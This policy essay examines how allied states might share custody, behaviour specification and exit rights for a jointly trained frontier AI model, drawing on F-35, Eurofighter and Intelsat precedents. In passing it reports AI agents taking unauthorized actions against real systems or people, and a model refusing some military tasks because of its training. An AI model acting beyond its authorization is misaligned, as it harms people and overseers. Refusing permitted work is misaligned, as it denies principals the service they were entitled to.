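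The partners could also share custody so that no state can release the weights alone. They would encrypt the file and split the key into four parts, one for each state, so that any three can reconstruct it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each state receives one other point on that parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two states cannot work out the key together.

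The number of parts required works much like a voting rule. If all four are necessary, any state can stop the others from restarting the model after maintenance, and a departing partner could block the project until its demands were met. If three are enough, no state can take the model or block it alone, but three of them can exclude the fourth, as the United States and its partners excluded Turkey from the F-35.

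Splitting the key protects the file only in storage. The chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever operates the computers might copy them then. Gomes describes hardware that could reduce this risk. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. With attestation, a chip proves which software it is running, and other mechanisms could limit how many copies run at once. He acknowledges that older chips and large-scale checking remain difficult. The state hosting the data center could still switch off the power or occupy the building, whatever the key holders had agreed.

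| Arrangement | What a departing state keeps | Who can change the model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Nothing | The operator | Sudden loss of access |
| One copy per state | A working model that ages | Each state, for its own copy | Theft or release from any site |
| Shared custody, three of four parts | Nothing, unless two others agree | Any three states together | The host seizes the site, or three states exclude the fourth |

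Shared custody does not require every state to use an identical model. A partner could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves, and run it at the guarded site, much as Israel runs its own software application on the F-35. Whether an adapter would be enough depends on what the state wants to change. Using one would also tie the state more closely to the project, because an adapter only works with the model it was made for.

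The partners would have to agree on who has custody of the model before the training run ends. They can start with shared custody and give each state a copy later, but they have no reliable way to take the copies back.

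## What states ask for when they ask for control over an AI's behavior

Agreeing on who holds a joint model's weights settles only part of what the partner states want. Governments often call what they want "sovereign AI", a phrase that covers at least five demands: assured access to a model, protection against an outside shutdown, the right to change what the model refuses or says, the right to inspect it, and the right to use it in war. A state can get one of these without the others. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where the government buys its models from private companies. These cases are good evidence of what a state demands, but weaker evidence of how allied governments would settle such demands among themselves.

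### Assured access and no outside shutdown

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Trump blames previous administrations for depending too much on single vendors and wants national security staff to have models as good as those the public can use. Because AI models age quickly, assured access has to include new versions as well as the current one.

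The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model it hosts, but the company would still be able to do it. Taken literally, the memorandum therefore requires the government to keep a copy of the weights on its own computers and have an official approve each update. Many agencies will probably settle for the contract. Even so, the American government is asking its suppliers for a stronger guarantee than it has given the F-35 partners, who depend on it for parts.

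According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, which suggests the White House expects some of these companies to be hard to replace.

Foreign customers have less protection. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to its chief executive (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). An American ally would not expect such treatment, but the case shows that a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from customers for political reasons.

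The United States is also encouraging other countries to use its technology. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reports that in July 2025 Trump set up a program to export "full-stack" American AI, meaning the chips and data centers as well as the models. A state that buys all of this gets access quickly but depends on American companies for every part.

### What the model refuses and says

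On the day he created the export program, Trump also signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that sets two principles for how the models that federal agencies buy should behave. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

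The White House budget director turned these principles into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every vendor must supply its acceptable-use rules, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that needs more can ask about post-training, content filters, and the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

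Under the rules, agencies should avoid asking for a model's weights where practicable. The government therefore specifies the behavior it wants and leaves the developer to produce it, much as an air force specifies an aircraft's range without designing the wing. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts receive little scrutiny. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget director extends them.

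In a joint project, the partners would first have to agree on what neutrality means. A European government might well consider a model biased if it had learned to avoid the idea of systemic racism. The conflict with Chinese practice is sharper, because a model that repeats official positions, as R1 did, cannot also meet the American demand for historical accuracy. Allies would disagree about fewer subjects, but they would still have to write one answer into the behavior specification or let each state choose its own.

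Experts disagree about whether one model can serve states with different rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two positions. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only its documentation, at least until a government requires changes to the model itself. The other is that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice already apply to the model, and that separate versions for each market cost so much that companies will follow the European rules everywhere. If the second position is right, the strictest partner in a joint project could set the model's behavior for everyone. But retraining a model is cheap, so this probably depends on the cost of testing each version.

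### The right to inspect

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which has a frontier AI developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are legally binding. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. Most of these states can therefore inspect a model only as far as its developer allows.

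Inspection matters because testers find behavior nobody intended. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, over ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. Two developers published similar reports. A state that receives only a developer's summary has to trust the developer to notice and disclose such behavior.

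A state can inspect an AI by reading the developer's documents, questioning a hosted model, or, most thoroughly, examining the weights and training data. Testing a hosted model reveals a lot about its behavior but lets the host see the questions. An intelligence agency may not want even an ally to know which weapons or people it asks about. Israel had a similar concern about electronic warfare on its F-35s. If the agency has the weights, it can run the tests in private.

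### The right to use it in war

Anthropic had supplied Claude on the US government's classified networks since June 2024. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name, issued a new AI strategy. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reports that the strategy gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

Anthropic refused to accept this for two uses that its contracts had never allowed: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei argued that mass surveillance threatens basic liberties even where it is legal, because AI can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, so better models might change his mind.

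The department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to force it to remove the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private production. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. At the end of February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

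Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim", and in August the judge found one designation unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks. The judges said Anthropic's motives did not matter under this law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

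The Pentagon faced three separate obstacles, which people often confused in the public argument. The contract prohibited two uses, and the parties could have removed those prohibitions by signing an amendment. The model also refused some tasks because of its training. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports that the court record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. None of these is obviously one of the two prohibited uses, so the Pentagon could have had reason to complain even if Amodei was right that those prohibitions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Finally, Anthropic might have changed the model later, which the government could have prevented only by controlling its own copy.

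Anthropic dealt with some of the refusals by developing Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov resembles a national variant of an aircraft, except that only the manufacturer can change it.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and turn to other American companies, but a partner government would have helped pay for the model and might have no good replacement. It also could not use its own courts or emergency powers to make an ally change the weights. Even "any lawful use" would be ambiguous, because a surveillance program that is legal in one member state may be illegal in another. The partners would have to agree whether each state would follow its own law when using the model or all would follow the strictest one.

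### Five levels of control over a model

The levels of control over the F-35 have rough equivalents in AI:

| Level | On the F-35 | With an AI model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the system | Call a hosted model | A ministry sends in reports and receives summaries |
| 2 | Change mission data | Set instructions | The ministry tells the model to use national legal terms |
| 3 | Add national weapons or sensors | Add tools | The model can search the army's stock of spare parts |
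| 4 | Alter the source code | Alter the weights | The state retrains the model to assess intercepted threats |
| 5 | Hold design leadership | Direct training | The state chooses the data and the behavior specification |

The comparison is weakest at level 2. An F-35's software uses whatever valid mission data the crew loads, whereas a model follows instructions only as far as its training allows. If a model refuses a ministry's instruction to assess an intercepted threat, rewording the instruction may help, but the ministry may also need to retrain the model. In his June memorandum, Trump demands that military AI be "steerable", which he defines as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior". This seems to require more than the ability to give instructions, and probably means that the government or its supplier must be able to reach level 4.

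Level 3 is easier with AI than with an aircraft, because a ministry can connect a database to a model with a fairly short program. The model may still refuse to use the database for some purposes.

The five demands do not line up neatly with the five levels:

| Demand | Level it requires | What the state also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assured access | 1 | A commitment to supply new versions, and enough chips |
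| No outside shutdown | 1 | A working copy on computers the state controls |
| Change what the model says | 2 for style and many topics, 4 for refusals it learned in training | Staff who can test the changes |
| Inspect the model | None in particular | Access to the weights, training data and test results |
| Use it in war | 1 for analysis, 3 to connect it to sensors or weapons, 4 if it refuses | Permission in the contract |

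A state could keep a sealed copy of the weights in its own data center, where nobody abroad could switch the model off, but have no right to alter them. Another state could help direct the training of a model hosted in an ally's country and lose access to it overnight. The second state has more influence over the model's behavior, but the first is safer in a crisis. Partners in a joint project may therefore want different rights, which would make a bargain between them easier.

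### Joint projects on paper

None of the main proposals for a joint frontier AI project has been carried out. Belfield models his allied project on the F-35 program and would include private companies as partners. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, researchers and energy. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

Belfield considers several ways to make decisions, including consensus, one vote per state, and a mixture of equal votes and votes based on funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. He rejects them because they could lead to deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. Suppose the United States pays 60 percent of the cost, Britain and Japan 15 percent each, and Canada 10 percent. Under the mixed rule, 40 of 100 votes are divided equally and 60 according to funding, so the United States would have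 46 votes and its allies 54.

| Rule | Can the United States decide alone? | Can the three allies overrule it? | Can Canada block a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No | No | Yes |
| One vote per state | No | Yes | No |
| Mixed votes | No, it has 46 | Yes, they have 54 | No |
| The United States decides after consulting | Yes | No | No |

Belfield expects the last arrangement, in which the American government would have the final word on the model, including how it behaves. It would still have to keep most of its allies reasonably satisfied, because they could leave. The allies' influence would therefore depend on how well they could do without the project.

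He proposes two forms of access. In the first, members use the model remotely, the project does all the post-training, and a state that leaves would presumably keep nothing. In the second, the project sends the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, which can retrain the model for national purposes. An international agency would watch for unauthorized copies and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities. The license would have to specify whether a departing state must delete its copy and who decides which changes are dangerous. If the American government decides, a state might have the weights but be unable to make the changes it joined the project to make.

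At first, members could leave without losing much. The project would start with a pilot, and the partners would decide every one or two years whether to pay for the next, larger model, as governments do between the phases of a weapons program. But Belfield suggests that if the project succeeds, it could absorb the remaining private and national projects, and manufacturers could sell their best chips mainly or only to it. A dissatisfied member would then find it much harder to buy a comparable model elsewhere or train its own, so the right to withdraw would be worth less as the project grew.

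Belfield also outlines a project without the United States that could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this second-best, useful mainly for giving the allies bargaining power, and he doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. Custody of the weights, post-training and the terms of exit would all still be open to negotiation. Schwab and colleagues count a model as frontier if its training took about 10²⁶ calculations or more, and no country outside the United States and China has a developer that has reached that level. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but below that threshold.

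Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks that such states should focus on governing how companies and agencies use AI, and that pursuing sovereignty will leave them on a "permanent periphery". His argument is stronger against a national model than against a joint one, since sharing the cost is meant to make up for each state's small size. He also assumes that foreign developers will keep supplying these states on acceptable terms.

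CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another common model. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering proposals, inspired by CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He likes the way CERN's members approved one larger machine at a time, but he rejects CERN as a general model because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. A member that leaves CERN loses access to its machines but can still use its published results. A member that left an AI project with military uses could lose both, because the project would keep its weights secret.

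Belfield briefly mentions Intelsat, an international satellite organization, as a precedent. It tied members' votes to their investment, which would suit states that pay very different amounts. But Intelsat's members were buying communications capacity, which they could divide by channel, whereas states that jointly build an AI could not divide a decision about whether it should help choose military targets.

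## What the weapons cases predict for a joint AI project

A government in a joint AI project would face much the same choice as one in a joint weapons program. It would compare the value of the model, minus its share of the cost, with the value of its outside option, minus the exit cost. Suppose three states have trained a model together and must decide whether to fund a €12 billion successor. They disagree about whether the model should help armed forces choose targets.

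State A wants this help and already has a national model in training. State B wants the model to refuse. State B has no AI developer, so it would retrain an open model if it left. State C supplies most of the chips and half the money, and slightly prefers a model that helps. The values are illustrative.

| € billion | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a model that helps choose targets | 10 | 5 | 13 |
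| Value of a model that refuses | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Share of the cost | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Outside option | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Exit cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of staying if the model helps | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Advantage of staying if the model refuses | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the model refuses, for example, A gets 7 − 3 = 4 by staying and 4 − 1 = 3 by leaving, so staying is better by 1. All three states do better by staying, whichever behavior they choose, but if A or B doesn't get the behavior it wants, it would lose only a little by leaving. Suppose they settle on refusal.

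### What would make each state leave

A's national model will be worth 9 when finished, and A still has to spend 5 on it, so the outside option is worth 4. If the partners put off their decision for a year, A may have spent 2 of that 5 by then. The finished model would still be worth 9, but A would have only 3 left to spend, so the outside option would be worth 6. Leaving would then bring A 5 and staying would still bring 4, so A would leave even though the joint project had not changed.

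B has good reason to stay in the project as long as the model refuses. If the other partners later decide that the model should help, B's advantage from staying falls from 4 to 1. Open models might then improve enough to raise B's outside option from 2 to 4, and B would get 3 by leaving and 2 by staying. If the model had kept refusing, B would have stayed despite the same improvement.

C cares more about security than about this behavior. Suppose A and B demand their own copies of the weights, and C counts the added risk of theft as a loss of 5. Staying would then be worth 12 − 5 − 6 = 1 to C, less than the 2 it would get by leaving.

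The partners could try to keep A by letting it train an adapter, the equivalent of a national variant, so that the model helps A's forces but still refuses to help everyone else's. If this is worth 2 to A after its costs, A gets 6 from staying and has no reason to leave. B might dislike paying for a model that helps anyone choose targets, but it would leave only if it valued that objection at more than 4.

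If A leaves anyway, B and C have to pay 4 and 8, but both are still better off staying. If C leaves, A and B have to pay 6 each, plus the cost of finding other chips. A would then leave if the model refused, and B would leave if it helped. Either way, the remaining state would have to pay 12 for a model worth at most 10 to it.

No government could specify a model's behavior in such exact numbers. The weapons cases can therefore suggest which changes make a state more likely to leave, but not how large a change would make it leave.

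### Five predictions

The partner most likely to leave a joint AI project is one already developing its own model. France had its own fighter, the ACX, when it refused to sign in Turin, while Germany had no alternative fighter in 1992 and stayed. France's national audit court reports in *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (Cour des comptes, 2018) that failed collaborations on armored vehicles in the 1990s led France to develop a tank and an infantry fighting vehicle alone. FCAS fits less well, because Germany gave up the joint fighter without having one of its own, although it could hope to join GCAP. For AI, the prediction holds only if the national developer keeps training new models, because a single good model is soon out of date.

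Such a partner may not leave quickly. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) finds that states losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw. Their bargaining position will not improve, whereas a rising state can expect better terms later. State A is rising, at least in AI, so it has reason to delay decisions until its own model is nearly ready. British officials suspected France of using a similar delay in 1985.

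A dispute over the model's behavior will partly be about who trains it. In 1985, France defended a thrust requirement that matched the engine SNECMA was planning. In an AI project, the company that does the post-training learns methods it can use in its next model, so a state may oppose a specification partly because it suits a foreign developer. This can happen only if at least two members have developers capable of doing the work.

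Some disputes are about the requirement itself. The United States and Germany tried to build a common tank, the MBT-70. In *Transatlantic Armaments Cooperation*, three American officers, Catington, Knudson and Yodzis (2000), write that the Germans expected intense fighting at fairly short range, while the Americans wanted to win at longer range. The disagreement over armament contributed significantly to the program's failure. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was also about what Claude would do and who could restrict it. The Pentagon was not trying to win the training work for itself.

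Withdrawal penalties are more likely to lead to a redesign than to secure a partner's commitment. If A's exit cost in the example rises from 1 to 3, leaving brings it 3 instead of 5, so it stays. But it would still gain 3 from a model that helps choose targets, so it will keep asking for one. The penalty makes its threat to leave less credible, but A can still vote against other proposals or pay late. Germany stayed in Eurofighter and got cheaper options and a slower program. The penalty for leaving MEADS got the United States to pay most of what it owed, but it then bought none of the systems.

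The prediction that a dissatisfied partner will get an exit or a redesign assumes that the partner can block something the others want. If the lead state can decide alone, a partner facing a high penalty may get neither.

A dominant partner will share configuration before it shares weights. The F-35 partners got some control over mission data, and Israel got its own application, but the United States has never agreed to give any of them the source code. The French defense economist Bellais argues in *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market* (2023) that American predominance lets the United States impose both military specifications and work-shares. A lead state in an AI project would probably let partners write instructions first, then connect their own tools and perhaps train adapters, and release the weights last, if at all. This applies mainly to the newest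 model, because the lead state gives up little by sharing an old one once open models have caught up with it.

A project can survive losing an ordinary member but probably not its main supplier of chips and money. Eurofighter continued without France, and the F-35 continued without Turkey, but Germany and Italy did not put MEADS into production after the United States withdrew. More recently, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Cancels Plan to Buy E-7 Wedgetails* reports that NATO dropped its plan to buy six of the radar aircraft after the United States withdrew. That plan was only a purchase, so the remaining allies had no joint development to continue.

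Some evidence contradicts this last prediction. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines withdrawals from 532 organizations and finds that an average member's exit did not make an organization more likely to die, while a founder's did. But the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival. The paper suggests that such exits may lead to reforms, bring the remaining members closer together, or end with the powerful state's return.

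But an organization is much easier to keep alive than a training program. In this study, an organization counted as dead only if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat. An AI project could meet every year and employ a small staff without training another competitive model.

The project may also have more than one main supplier state. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, and some of the most important of these companies are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Netherlands might therefore contribute little money but be harder to replace than a member that pays several times as much. If the Netherlands left, the effect would come mainly when the project needed the next generation of chips.

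Each prediction could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The partner with a national model is likeliest to leave | States without a developer leave as often |
| Behavior disputes are partly about who trains the model | Disputes are just as hard to settle when only one member could do the training |
| Penalties produce redesign more than loyalty | Members with high exit costs stop asking for changes |
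| Configuration comes before weights | A lead state hands over its newest weights while still refusing adapters |
| A project cannot survive losing its main supplier | The remaining members train a competitive new model |

A single case would not settle any of these predictions, since even the best predictions about states have exceptions. The prediction about who trains the model would also be hard to judge without knowing what the partners offered each other in private.

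### How often partners leave

France's exit in 1985, the American withdrawal from MEADS and the collapse of FCAS are well documented partly because they were failures. Programs that keep their members attract less attention, so famous cases probably make exits look more common than they are. There seems to be no published count of partner exits from joint weapons programs.

In 2018, France was taking part in 27 joint weapons programs, which absorbed about a quarter of its investment in conventional weapons. The French audit court based a report on six of them. It called a family of antiaircraft missiles, which had an integrated manufacturer and agreed requirements, a success. The Tiger helicopter worked but was expensive, and governments cut their orders. The FREMM frigate program was closer to two parallel national programs than to a joint one. The court also recalled a failed attempt to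 build aircraft carriers with Britain, on which France spent about €200 million and got nothing.

These figures do not give a failure rate, because the 27 programs are a snapshot of one year, while the failures the court mentions are spread over three decades. The six programs it examined had also all lasted long enough to be audited, so the sample excludes early collapses.

Catington and his fellow officers reviewed nine transatlantic programs and considered them largely successful. The programs included a rocket launcher, an upgrade of the F-16 fighter, and MIDS, which lets allied pilots exchange information. The F-35 program was also among the nine, but in 2000 it was too young to judge. The officers had also chosen the programs themselves. They wrote that transatlantic cooperation as a whole had been modest and difficult, and concluded that joint programs are "hard but achievable".

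They explain that Seasparrow and the Rolling Airframe Missile, two of the successes, both protect ships, and that the navies developing them faced the same threat from cruise missiles in the same environment. This made it easier to agree on a requirement. By the same reasoning, states might find it easier to keep a joint AI project together if its model only defends computer networks than if it also has to answer questions about history and religion.

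Bellais adds the Storm Shadow missile, called Scalp in France, and the Boxer armored vehicle to the list of successes. He thinks European programs have often disappointed and sees little sign that governments learned from them, but he does not consider defense cooperation doomed. Civilian aircraft such as the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 had similar difficulties, so some of the trouble comes from building complicated things with many partners.

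The best data on withdrawals are for international organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and more than 500 organizations. By some calculations, about 90 percent of threats to withdraw were never carried out. Such threats can still work, as in 2018, when the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs, and withdrew the threat.

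Weapons programs probably lose partners more often than this. A state usually remains a member of an organization unless it acts to leave, whereas each new phase of a weapons program requires partners to commit large sums, and a state can leave by not signing. A joint AI project that funded one model at a time would resemble a weapons program. But its members should still expect many more threats to leave than exits.

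### Where an AI model differs from an aircraft

Copies of the weights would change the partners' bargaining power. If A leaves the project in the example without a copy, C's share of the cost rises by 2. If A takes a copy, and C counts the risk of a leak as a loss of 3, A's exit leaves C worse off by 5, so C should be willing to concede more than twice as much to prevent it. The risk also gives C a good reason to refuse copies from the start, but no extra reason to leave, because a leak would harm C whether C stayed in the project or trained a model alone.

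If A has only remote access, it is in a weaker position than most departing weapons partners. Germany kept the complete results of MEADS, but A would lose the model as soon as it left. A partner that holds the weights therefore probably has more bargaining power than the weapons cases suggest, and a partner that doesn't hold them probably has less.

A departing partner's copy could also be dangerous. If A's copy leaked without its safeguards, criminals could use it against B and C. The Rafale, by contrast, was unlikely to do anything worse to France's former partners after 1985 than take export orders from them. The possibility of a leak would also make expelling a partner that holds the weights riskier than expelling Turkey from the F-35 program was.

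Fast AI progress makes some of these problems smaller. Most international organizations require a state to wait six months to a year between announcing its exit and leaving, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Open models are only months behind the best ones, so a copy of the joint model frozen on the day a state gave notice would probably be no better than an open model a year later.

The partners could build this into their agreement by promising a departing state the frozen copy only after the full year. The state would get a working model that nobody could switch off. The others would give away little of their lead, and by then the copy should not be much more dangerous than the open models anyone could download. A delayed copy would not satisfy a state that leaves because it needs the newest model for its armed forces.

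Faster progress also makes disputes more frequent, but each one matters less. An air force has to live with the size of its fighter for decades, whereas a state that loses an argument over one model can raise it again for the next. Rejoining should also be easier. Germany is finding it difficult to join GCAP because the aircraft's design is already well advanced, but a state could rejoin an AI project when the partners plan a new training run. About half of the states that withdraw from international organizations later return. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. States may therefore leave a joint AI project more often than they leave fighter programs, but also be more likely to return.

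### CERN, Intelsat and nuclear cooperation

Some researchers think arms programs are the wrong precedent. The research organization Forethought (2025) argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that the most advanced AI will be useful for almost everything and mainly serve commercial purposes, not military or scientific ones. It prefers the precedent of Intelsat, a satellite organization through which several states built a strategically important technology together and ran it as a business.

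If most of a model's value comes from ordinary work in offices and hospitals, losing a dispute about military targets matters less to a state. But A's national model could do the same work, so commercial value gives A a reason to stay only if it would earn more from the joint model than from its own.

A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies the Intelsat model in detail to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Eight other founding members would share 15 percent. Changing the main principles of the behavior specification or releasing the weights would require two thirds of all votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

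Under these rules, the United States or any four of the nine founders could block any such change. That would protect the smaller members from sudden changes but make the first specification very hard to revise. The states that wrote it would have a lasting advantage, much like an air force whose preferred weight limit is written into the contract.

To stop the United States from seizing the project, the proposal also divides the encrypted weights among the founders and gives the leaders of each founding state access to switches that can shut down the data centers. The F-35 case suggests that Washington would resist these measures. Forethought's answer is that America's allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". That argument depends on the allies' outside options, so the weapons cases remain relevant even to a project modeled on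 Intelsat. Forethought acknowledges that the proposal's details are almost certainly wrong.

Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so states shared them, as they do at CERN. The largest AI training runs are becoming too expensive in the same way. CERN is therefore a good precedent for paying for large machines, but a poor one for resolving disputes over how an AI should behave, because its members never had to agree on how particles should behave.

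Belfield compares his plan for licensed copies of the model weights to nuclear fuel supply, in which a central plant enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by measuring what is left, but someone can steal a copy of the weights without removing the original. The comparison works better for chips, which are physical and come from very few manufacturers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods that also have civilian uses, more than for many steps in the chip supply chain.

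The most serious objection is that states may behave differently if they believe AGI is close. A country that expects to lose all its influence if another builds AGI first might make sacrifices that no government would make for a fighter. None of the weapons cases tests this, since nobody thought that missing out on Eurofighter would end a country's independence. The American atomic bomb project during the Second World War is probably a closer comparison. Belfield writes that Britain and Canada gave it research and some scientists but had no part in its decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.
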